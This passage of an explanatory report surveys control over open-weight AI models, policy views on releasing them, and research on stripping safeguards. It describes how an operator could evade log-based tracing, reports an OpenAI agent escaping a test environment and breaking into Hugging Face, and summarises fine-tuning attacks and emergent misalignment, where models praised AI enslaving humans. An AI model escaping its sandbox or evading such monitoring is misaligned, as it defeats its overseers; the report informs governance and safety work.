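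An operator who expects this can put a program in front of the model to rewrite incoming text. The researchers tested such a program on an agent that ran Qwen3.5-9B and solved hacking exercises by finding a secret string on a website. Without instructions to look for codes, the program let through 30 per cent of those on the site's landing page, but 86 per cent of those on the page with the secret string. It cannot cut much from that page without removing the string the agent needs.

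Chocron and colleagues therefore also hide signals in the content itself, such as an unusual combination of subject and tone. The investigators secretly choose some signals from a larger list, and count it as a match if enough of them appear in the log. Suppose the list has 20 possible signals, the investigators use 5, and 2 are enough for a match. An operator who removes 10 of the 20 from all incoming text escapes only if at least 4 of the 5 are among them:

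P = [C(10,4) × C(10,1) + C(10,5)] / C(20,5) = 2,352 / 15,504 ≈ 0.15

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If the investigators use 10 signals instead of 5, the operator's chance of escape falls to about 1 in 1,800. Removing half of all signals would also give the operator's agent a distorted picture of what people write to it.

The method requires a host that keeps logs and is willing to search them. It covers open models at hosts such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, but the researchers exclude agents whose operators run the model entirely on their own machines, where only the suspected operator has a log.

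### Chip owners

Companies that own chips keep some control over large models. At four bits per weight, the 2.4 trillion parameters of Qwen3.8 take up 1,200 gigabytes, as much memory as fifty 24-gigabyte graphics cards. Most people would need to rent machines to run it, and the cloud company can check who they are and end the contract. It has no such control over someone who runs the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B on a single card at home.

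Some researchers hope to keep control through hardware locking, which makes a model run only on particular secured chips. Casper and colleagues consider this useful for niche applications at best, because it requires specialised hardware that smaller organisations may not be able to afford. Developers could also publish a model in encrypted form, so that users need their help to encrypt each input. Existing methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while even the small Qwen4 has 35 billion.

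A developer could also publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server. The user's computer would have to contact the server for every token, which is slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part. All three methods work only if the developer adopts them before release, so they don't affect the ordinary Qwen files people already have. Casper and colleagues do not count models released this way as open-weight in the usual sense.

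### Deployers and the services that agents need

The deployer has the most direct control over a self-hosted agent. The furniture shop can read the agent's logs, limit its tools, require approval for expensive orders, or turn the machine off. But these measures protect the public only if the deployer wants them to, and a fraudster who runs the same model in the same harness can delete the approval rule.

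Even the fraudster's agent needs other companies' services to do much harm. It has to send its invoices through an e-mail provider and receive the money through a bank. These companies can refuse a login, limit the number of messages or hold a payment, whichever model the agent uses. They are therefore the only outside parties with regular power over a fully self-hosted agent.

However, each service can act only within its own system. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that malfunctions and floods discussion forums with spam. A forum can cancel the agent's access key and block its IP address, but the agent can continue on other forums, whose owners don't know about the first forum's complaint. Services also can't prevent harm that doesn't involve them, such as a model explaining to its user how to make a weapon.

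### Agent identifiers

Services could coordinate better if they could tell when they were dealing with the same agent and knew whom to contact about it. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI as its source. OpenAI had separately noticed strange activity in its test, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

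Chan and colleagues propose that each running agent carry an identifier, much as an aircraft carries a tail number. The identifier would consist of a code for the system and a code for the session, with links to documentation, past incidents and any other agents that started this one or that it started. Every forum targeted by the spamming agent would report the same identifier, and the company running the agent could shut it down.

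For others to trust an agent's identifier, nobody should be able to alter it in transit, forge one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To keep a genuine identifier from being attached to a different agent, the company that runs the agent could cryptographically bind the identifier to each output.

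This is easiest if a hosting company issues the identifiers, because it can see which model is running and for whom. Chan and colleagues left open how people who run their own models would get identifiers, and warned that they might otherwise be locked out of services or forced to use a host. They suggested a free, automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that software can generate cryptographically, without a central provider. These would be unique, but a fraudster could keep generating new ones.

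Identifying the model would not help much either. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes a model's identity, which a hash of its weights (a short code calculated from the whole file) can establish, from an agent's identity, which depends on its instructions, tools and credentials. Every unmodified copy of a Qwen model has the same hash, so the hash can't distinguish the shop's agent from the fraudster's. If the shop or the fraudster fine-tunes the weights, the hash changes completely.

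For a self-hosted agent, then, the useful part is the credential, a digital proof that a known person or company authorised the agent. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends credentials that cover only certain actions, expire after a time and cannot be passed on by the agent. The furniture shop could give its agent a credential that allows it to book deliveries and expires after a day. If the agent booked the same delivery 400 times, the parcel company could cancel the credential and phone the shop. The parcel company would still have to trust the shop about which model was running, because the shop's computer could attach the credential to any model's output.

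Long chains of agents make control harder. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which examines liability for AI agents, describes a hypothetical case in which a hosted model starts fifteen copies of an open Qwen model, one of which may have made the harmful decision. It argues that nobody can judge whether a person was negligent until investigators know which AI acted and who sent it. *AI Identity* adds that an agent should be able to pass on only some of its own permissions.

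An identifier also can't stop a self-hosted model from running, and a dishonest operator can leave it out and let the agent log in as a human. Chan and colleagues suggest that services restrict users who fail a test for being human and show no identifier, but they acknowledge that software increasingly passes such tests. Identifiers could also reduce honest users' privacy, since companies could use them to track people across services. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend only limited trials, mainly for large payments and for agents that contact people, and would still let agents without identifiers use services. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale.

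### What deployers gain

Much of the control that developers lose goes to the people who run the models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The shutdown would not have affected a company running Qwen on its own machines.

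The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5, but an article in Lawfare reports a loss of trust among users around the world. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

A deployer can also keep a model version unchanged. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o in April 2025, its customers received the flattering version and then the correction without choosing either. The furniture shop can keep the weights it has tested for as long as it likes and try out a new version before switching, though any faults in the old version remain until it switches.

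Self-hosting keeps private data on the premises and lets a clinic with an unreliable internet connection keep working when the line is down. A company that has the weights on its own machine can also examine the model's internal calculations or hire someone to do so, while customers of a hosted model usually see only its answers. Few small companies have the skills to do this themselves, but they can benefit from outside researchers who study the same weights.

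A deployer that doesn't depend on the model's developer can still depend on other companies. Another Lawfare article reports that countries such as Malaysia describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", but argues that the weights are useless without other components that cost far more. A company that runs Qwen on rented machines can lose access to them. Another shut-off like the one in June would stop the part of DoorDash's code reviewer that runs on Claude Fable 5.

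## Three views on what should be done

After a developer releases a model's weights, deployers, chip owners and the companies whose services agents need hold most of the remaining control. People draw three different conclusions from this. Some want developers to keep publishing weights freely. Others would base any limits on a model's release on its safety test results, regardless of who developed it. A third group, mainly in Washington, wants to keep Chinese models out of important American systems.

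Each group worries about a different kind of control. Supporters of open weights mostly want to protect deployers' control over their own agents. People who favour tests are most concerned about misuse by others, such as the fraudster with the fake invoices. The American lawmakers are mainly concerned with a state's power over the technology on its territory.

### Keep weights open

The US government once leaned towards openness. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, examined whether to restrict powerful models with public weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor these models and to act as they became more capable. The agency reported before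 DeepSeek released R1 and before the use of agents rose sharply in 2025.

Supporters of open weights now rely less on a lack of evidence and more on the harm that restrictions would do. Their case has five premises:

1. Restricting downloads leaves a deeper weakness in place. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They did not have the weights. They used the service through which OpenAI let customers fine-tune the model, and the same attack worked on Meta's open Llama 2.

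2. People who lose one source of AI look for another that is harder to watch. American export controls did not stop a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools they had prohibited. If a government banned Qwen downloads, the furniture shop might take a copy from an unofficial site and know less about who had altered it.

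3. Most countries cannot train an advanced model of their own. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions with the graphics chips that AI needs. The United States and China have 49 such regions between them, and the rest of the world has 52. Without open weights, everyone else would have to buy access from a few foreign companies and send them their data.

4. Defenders need models that they can change and run themselves. A hospital that is investigating a break-in may not want to send its records to an outside company, and a hosted model may refuse to analyse the attacker's code. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* argues that defenders need both open and closed models at the frontier, so that they can choose the right one for each job.

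5. Outside researchers need the weights to check what developers say. Some research into how a model works internally is impossible through an API. Tse and colleagues cite the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, which appeared in 2025, for two further points. Open release lets regulators, civil society and other developers look for faults, and it gives people outside the leading companies some influence over how AI is governed.

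From these premises, supporters conclude that governments should control how people use models and agents, and leave the weights free to download.

Gomes disputes the objection that the gap between rich and poor countries will close by itself. Although running a model as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024, the computing power for training advanced models is still concentrating in a few places, and a country that buys cheap access from abroad still depends on the seller. Gomes concedes that cheaper models make unsupervised misuse easier, which makes some form of control more urgent.

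### What supporters of open weights propose

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, soon after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance to improve AI safety* (2026) lists Hugging Face among the partners, along with Dell and the security company CrowdStrike. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia wants to combine openness with strong safeguards, rules against malicious use, rigorous testing and quick repairs.

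Much of this work concerns the harness. Nvidia argues that an agent's safety depends on its identity, permissions, guardrails and logs as well as its model, and that defenders can improve these more easily if the software is open. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes Nvidia's free framework NOOA, which is meant to make agents easier to test, trace and audit.

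Gomes would put controls into the chips. One design, FlexHEG, adds a security processor to each AI chip and seals it in a tamper-proof enclosure. The chip could then prove facts about its work without revealing the model, for example that a training run had stayed below a given amount of computing. Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs, the most capable models would run only as registered copies, and chips that failed to report at regular intervals would lose some of their abilities. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the system.

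Gomes acknowledges that existing chips would keep working for years without these controls. The rule about registered copies would also be hard to combine with letting anyone download the most capable models. In practice, this plan protects free downloads mainly for models below the frontier.

### Who benefits from open weights

Many supporters have a commercial reason for their view. Nvidia sells chips that people need to run downloaded models, and it runs a coalition whose members build open models together on its cloud service. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Alibaba gives away many Qwen models, but it sells cloud computing and keeps its best model, Qwen4-Max, closed.

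Companies can support open-weight AI without publishing their own weights. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter in July backing open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although they offer mostly closed models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, had not signed.

National interests matter too. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes about countries that cannot afford to train their own models. China wants its companies to keep their foreign customers. In July, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China opposes technological blockades and drawing lines between countries by ideology (Global Times, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Later that month, the Ministry of Commerce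 rejected American threats to punish Chinese companies for training on the outputs of American models.

The same article, from a state-run newspaper, quotes Chinese experts who call the inquiry into DoorDash protectionist. They argue that "national security" is a pretext, because companies can download open models and run them themselves, and that American businesses and consumers will end up paying more. These are objections to treating Chinese models differently from American ones, so a country could accept them and still require strict tests for every model.

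### Let tested danger decide

The most direct argument for such tests comes from Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Together with Tse and colleagues' framework, their case runs as follows:

1. Nobody can take back a release, so the developer has to look for danger beforehand. The absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that the next model is safe. Without tests, people may discover that a model crossed a dangerous line only after someone has misused it.

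2. Open-weight models differ too much for one rule. Among the ten text models that people downloaded most from Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others. A rule strict enough for the largest would be pointless for the smallest.

3. Danger crosses borders. A fraudster in one country can download a model published in another, so every country is exposed to the loosest standard anywhere.

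4. Companies that set their own standards reach conflicting decisions. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated in the same month, scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks did not measure the dangers Anthropic had tested for, but nobody had a common test to settle the matter.

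5. A developer can share a model without publishing it to everyone. Researchers can often do their work through restricted access, which keeps many of the benefits of openness and leaves the developer some control.

On this view, a developer should release a model only as openly as its test results justify, and the same tests should apply to Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) provides a research programme for this approach, though it describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". Its more than 100 contributors include employees of Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic. It treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries share, because the risks cross borders once the weights are released. Its priorities include testing what a model could do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm,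 filtering dangerous material out of training data, and tracing harmful derivative models. It also says societies should prepare for misuse, since prevention will sometimes fail.

### How tiered release would work for one model

Suppose Alibaba wanted to publish the weights of Qwen4-Max and followed the framework of Tse and colleagues. The test results in this example are invented.

Alibaba's testers would start by assessing what an attacker could turn the model into, because a release reaches people with very different skills and resources at once. Ordinary users run the files unchanged. Skilled developers can fine-tune the model on one machine with published tools, professional teams can retrain all of it, and a few organisations have resources comparable to Alibaba's.

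The testers would therefore train Qwen4-Max to stop refusing, connect it to hacking tools and try it on 100 practice networks. Suppose the normal model breaks into 5 because it usually refuses, and the altered one breaks into 40. If Alibaba planned only to host the model, it could assess the version customers would use, with its filters and monitoring in place. If it planned to publish the weights, it would have to plan for the altered model's results, since users could retrain the model the same way.

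The next step is to estimate the marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do without it. If the best model already available for download breaks into 34 networks after the same treatment, Qwen4-Max adds 6. Each such increase may seem acceptable, but five further releases that each added 6 would bring the total to 70. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to review the overall trend from time to time.

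The result also depends on how well society can defend itself. Forty break-ins would be less worrying if hospitals and power companies had already fixed the weaknesses the model exploits. The framework has no formula for this and leaves the developer to judge whether the model's abilities, its likely users and the conditions of its use together create more risk than society can absorb.

Alibaba would then place Qwen4-Max in one of three zones. In the green zone, it would publish the weights with full documentation and track reports of problems. In the red zone, it would suspend the release until a new evaluation showed that the danger had fallen.

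The yellow zone covers models that are tolerable only with extra precautions. Alibaba could first give Qwen4-Max to selected security companies, much as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, so they could fix the weaknesses it found. Alibaba could then offer the model through its API, where it can still refuse requests. After that, approved researchers might download the weights under an agreement. Özcan and colleagues compare this to the UK Biobank, which gives trusted scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a closed environment where they can work with the model without receiving the weights.

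Alibaba could stop at any of these steps if something went wrong, but it would have less control once researchers had the weights, because a researcher could leak them. If Alibaba published the weights and later found that the model belonged in the red zone, it could only warn people and help them defend themselves.

### Who would set the tiers

Supporters of tiers disagree about who should define them. Tse and colleagues leave most decisions to developers but recommend outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed ones. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds and tests, because formal international standards take too long to negotiate.

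Toh and Jain would have regulators or independent evaluators assign each system to one of three tiers. Systems for learning would have freely available weights. Systems for research and business would require identity checks, which would become stricter as models become more capable. Frontier systems' weights would not be available for public download. An evaluator would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. The highest rating would determine the tier, so a developer could not get looser rules by describing a powerful model as educational.

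The furniture shop's agent shows why this could be difficult. In Toh and Jain's scheme, a system moves towards the strictest tier if it works for long periods with authority to act on its own. The shop could move its agent closer to that tier by deleting the rule that an employee must approve expensive orders, without changing the model's weights. A regulator who rates Qwen before its release cannot know which harness people will put around it.

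Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, and that most of the world would have to do without them. They think withholding these models may still be the safest course, especially if many governments agree on it.

Some companies would benefit from this view as well. Z.AI, which helped to write the framework, publishes the GLM models and is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign companies that face American trade restrictions. It would benefit from a rule that ignores a developer's nationality. Companies that sell only hosted models would gain from strict tests, which delay free competitors, and large developers can afford testing more easily than small ones.

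### Keep Chinese models out of systems that matter

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party do not think that a developer's nationality is irrelevant. Their November 2026 report treats Chinese open-weight models as a threat to national security. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), published in June by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a broader version of the argument. Between them they rely on five premises:

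1. Chinese developers answer to the Chinese state. CNAS argues that the Chinese Communist Party tolerates no independent centres of power and uses AI for political control, economic dominance and competition with other great powers. Alibaba's engineers may have no wish to harm a dental practice in Ohio, but on this view they could not refuse an order from Beijing.

2. Cheap technology that works spreads faster than governments react. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE endangered American telephone and data networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Drones from the Chinese company DJI similarly became common among police forces, farmers and power companies before the federal government moved to restrict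 new foreign-made models in December 2025.

3. A model is harder to trace than a radio or a drone. Anyone can download it, adapt it, give it a new name and build it into another product. The House committees point out that a buyer may then receive the original model's training and behaviour without knowing where they came from.

4. Dependence gives China power even if nobody in Beijing does anything. According to CNAS, widespread use of Chinese models spreads the Party's ideology and security flaws into foreign software, and gives Chinese intelligence more to attack. The committees add that Chinese developers can change their terms once customers rely on them.

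5. The danger depends on what a Chinese model can do, however good American models are. A model that could run a cyberattack without human help would threaten the United States even if an American one could do it better. CNAS warns that attention to rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

The United States should therefore keep these models out of the places where they could do the most damage, and act before they become common there.

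### How far the Huawei comparison goes

Comparing AI models with phone masts is most useful for showing that the models are harder to identify. An inspector can read the maker's name on a mast, but Cursor's customers had no label telling them that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model.

The comparison with network equipment works less well for removal. The committees say replacing a model can take months, and DoorDash's longest estimate was six months, while replacing network equipment takes years. Networks also usually need updates and repairs from the equipment's maker, whereas Airbnb's copies of Qwen run on American servers and need nothing from Alibaba. That independence does not help if the weights contain a flaw or a hidden behaviour, which is why the committees and CNAS put so much emphasis on how the models were trained.

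### What the American proposals would change

The House committees would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work, and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. As Bot Mutiny describes the proposals, Airbnb could keep using Qwen to answer guests, because that is neither federal work nor critical infrastructure. But *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) notes that the committees caution American companies against using Chinese models more generally. The committees also want a record of which models each product contains.

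The lawmakers do not oppose open weights as such. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the two chairmen want developers of American open-weight models to have access to federal computing resources, and want government agencies to use their products. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with a similar aim, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

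CNAS makes six recommendations, none of which is a ban. It wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 the department had published only three, each weeks or months after the model's release. The department would also write testing guidelines for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers, and report twice a year on China's AI industry. The government's cybersecurity agency would issue warnings, the Energy Department would run secret tests that imitate attacks, and the State Department would meet allies every month to share what they know.

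In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their computer systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). In November, Reuters reported that the White House was considering a milder measure that would require private companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models.

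These policies would benefit American developers. Federal computing and government contracts would help companies that publish weights, such as Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines, and warnings about Chinese models could also win customers for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese experts in Global Times think helping American companies is the policies' real purpose. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told Smalley that companies choose the cheaper product and ignore security, and that China knows this and uses state money to drive out competitors. If he is right, the market will not solve the problem without government help.

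### Common ground

All three groups accept that today's safeguards can fail after someone fine-tunes a model, and that governments have little hope of recalling weights that are already public. None of them wants to abolish open-weight models, and even the House committees want more American ones. All three also want better testing. Nvidia calls for rigorous evaluation, Tse and colleagues build their framework on it, and CNAS wants results within three days.

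Two cases show how much the three views still differ. If an American company wanted to publish a model that could break into hospital networks once someone removed its safeguards, people who rely on tests would hold the weights back. The proposals aimed at Chinese models would not stop the release, and many supporters of open weights would prefer to publish the model and strengthen the hospitals' defences. If an electricity company used a small Qwen model to help control its grid, and the model had passed every safety test, the House committees would probably still want it removed because it is Chinese. The other two groups would see no reason to treat it differently from an American model.

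### Five points of disagreement

The groups disagree on five questions, each with its own body of evidence:

1. Do safeguards survive fine-tuning and combination with other models? Gomes expects determined users to strip them from almost any model that they can fine-tune, while Tse and colleagues see promise in removing dangerous material before training begins. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers attack the safeguards.

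2. Can a company trust weights that it runs itself? Supporters of open weights answer that a company can inspect the model and limit what its agent may do. CNAS cites a US government test in which agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The House committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

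3. How much danger do open-weight agents add? Tse and colleagues compare a new model with what people can already obtain, whereas CNAS looks at what it can do in absolute terms. Both approaches need capability tests and records of real attacks.

4. Can law reach a chain of modified models? The House committees think that a standard for provenance, the record of which model another was made from and by whom, would help to enforce their restrictions. Gomes doubts that rules based on the amount of computing can catch the most dangerous changes, because these cost almost nothing. The texts of the laws and licences, and what happens to licence terms as people modify and republish models, bear on this dispute.

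5. Who gains when capable models are free? Gomes sees a way for poorer countries to escape dependence on a few foreign companies, while the House committees see a Chinese strategy to create dependence. Prices, download figures and the ownership of computing power offer some evidence for each.

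## Do safeguards survive fine-tuning and combination?

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but determined fine-tuning removes these refusals. They can also weaken when a company fine-tunes the model for harmless reasons. Dangerous knowledge that a model never learned is much harder to add, although a search tool can supply some of it. Models that pass every test on their own can still do harm in combination.

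### Why refusals are easy to undo

After its initial training, a model will continue almost any text, so developers train it further on examples in which it declines harmful requests. This mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. A model that refuses to explain how to break into a hospital's network may still have the relevant facts in its weights, and a little more training can reverse the refusal.

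The early evidence comes from the experiment that Gomes cites, which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, raised the share of test requests to which it gave harmful answers from less than 2 per cent to nearly 90 per cent. For a small Llama 2 model, the share rose from less than 1 per cent to about half.

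Later estimates are similar. Gomes reports a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that safeguards can be removed in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues think an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove the safeguards from even a model built to withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights). In their view, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work difficult.

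Removing safeguards from the largest models is harder because fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the main threat to come from well-resourced groups. But only one such group needs to succeed, because everyone else can download its altered copy. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models, which makes a failure of their safeguards more serious.

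### Safeguards lost by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned the two models on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, with no harmful purpose. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers still rose from about 5 per cent to more than 30 per cent, and the Llama model's rose from under 1 per cent to between 16 and 19 per cent. These rates are far below those of the deliberate attack.

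A likely reason is that such collections contain almost no refusals, so training on them makes the model more inclined to do whatever the user asks. The furniture shop's records have the same gap, because its employees answered thousands of questions about deliveries and seldom had to turn anyone down. After training on those records, the shop's agent might be more likely to tell a caller where another customer lives.

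According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have found that compressing a model or merging it with another can damage its safeguards, as fine-tuning can. The shop runs a four-bit version of Qwen with an adapter on top, so a safety score for the original weights may not apply to the shop's model.

Users can easily make such changes without checking the result. The ready-made fine-tuning instruction on Qwen's page for Qwen4-35B-A3B ends with uploading the model. A similar instruction for compression has the coding agent reload the new model and report its memory use. Neither includes a safety test, though a separate instruction lets the user run a benchmark of their choice.

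### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found this by accident and named it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. Then they asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how a bored person might pass the time.

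On eight such questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. Some praised the idea of AI enslaving humans, and others recommended dangerous activities. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers chose these eight questions partly because they brought out the effect, and on a wider set the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent. The open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, trained on the same data, gave harmful or hostile answers to the eight questions roughly 5 per cent of the time.

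Two control experiments help explain the cause. Models trained on the same requests with secure code in reply behaved normally. Models trained on the insecure code, but with requests that said it was for teaching a computer security class, also showed almost no misalignment. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant was deceiving someone who trusted it.

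The effect also differs from a loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code still refused most requests that were openly harmful, while models trained to comply with such requests gave far fewer hostile answers to the ordinary questions. A company that only checks whether its model still refuses could miss the problem.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a partial explanation. OpenAI researchers looked for patterns in a model's internal calculations that grew stronger after such training. One of the most important is normally active on text by or about morally dubious characters. When the researchers strengthened this pattern in the original model, it gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in the fine-tuned model, that model improved. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to write like a bad character in general, which fitted the insecure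 code but affected its other answers too.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a small change can be enough to misalign a model. They trained Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about sport, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. In a larger model, they produced it with a rank-1 adapter, in which every row of the change to the weights is a multiple of a single pattern.

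### Fine-tuning in good faith

Suppose the furniture shop's employees used to write "your parcel is on its way" when they didn't know where it was. Like the insecure code, those replies would train the model on examples of an assistant misleading people who trust it. The danger is probably smaller than in the experiments, where every example was bad, because most of the shop's replies would be honest. The shop still has reason to remove the dishonest ones, since they could make the model behave badly in other situations too.

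Repairs can be easy if the company notices the problem. The OpenAI researchers restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples. A company that trained an adapter can stop loading it.

Detecting misalignment takes more test questions than a small business might expect. If 5 per cent of a model's answers are misaligned, a test of 20 questions will miss the problem 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). With 100 questions, that falls to 0.6 per cent. If one answer in 1,000 is misaligned, the shop needs about 3,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The questions also have to cover subjects other than furniture.

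Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, the training method or the agent's tools change. The same rule makes sense for the shop. In the meantime, the harness's approval rule for expensive orders still works, whatever the fine-tuning did to the model.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with the relevant documents filtered out. They flagged suspicious documents by searching for listed terms, then had a small language model examine only those. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing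 power used for training.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had added safeguards after training. The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

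Bengio and colleagues call data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release", and Tse and colleagues also rank it among the most durable. But the 6.9-billion-parameter model is small, and nobody yet knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need much stricter filters. The 300 million tokens were also less than a thousandth of the original training text, so a determined group could train on more.

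Other attempts at filtering have failed. According to Casper and colleagues, the filter that OpenAI's researchers examined in gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to find out why. Filtering seems to work when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow scientific topics, and for general tendencies such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. It also offers little protection against the fraudster with the fake invoices, who needs only a model that writes good business letters.

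A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a text containing the answer. This matters most for agents, which can search the web and read what they find. A filtered model might search less well than one that knows the subject, as beginners usually search less well than experts, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this with large models.

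### What Alibaba removed from Qwen4

Stan reports that Alibaba filtered Qwen4-Max's training data, removing material meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks and keeping material about defensive tasks, such as finding and repairing software flaws. Alibaba also added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026) also reports that Alibaba removed the cyberattack data.

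Filtering may not remove much of a model's hacking ability, because finding a flaw is much of an attacker's work, even when the goal is to repair it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security at all.

The measure matters least for Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba can still refuse requests. For the open Qwen4-35B-A3B, safeguards depend on what is in the weights. TechNode's report on its release mentions training for sustained knowledge work and for coding tasks such as websites and games, but no removed data or added safety training. Alibaba may still have done both, since the two models belong to the same generation and a company could easily reuse its filtered data for the smaller one. Until Alibaba publishes the details, a company that downloads the open model should not assume that it received the same treatment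 as Qwen4-Max.

### Tamper-resistant training

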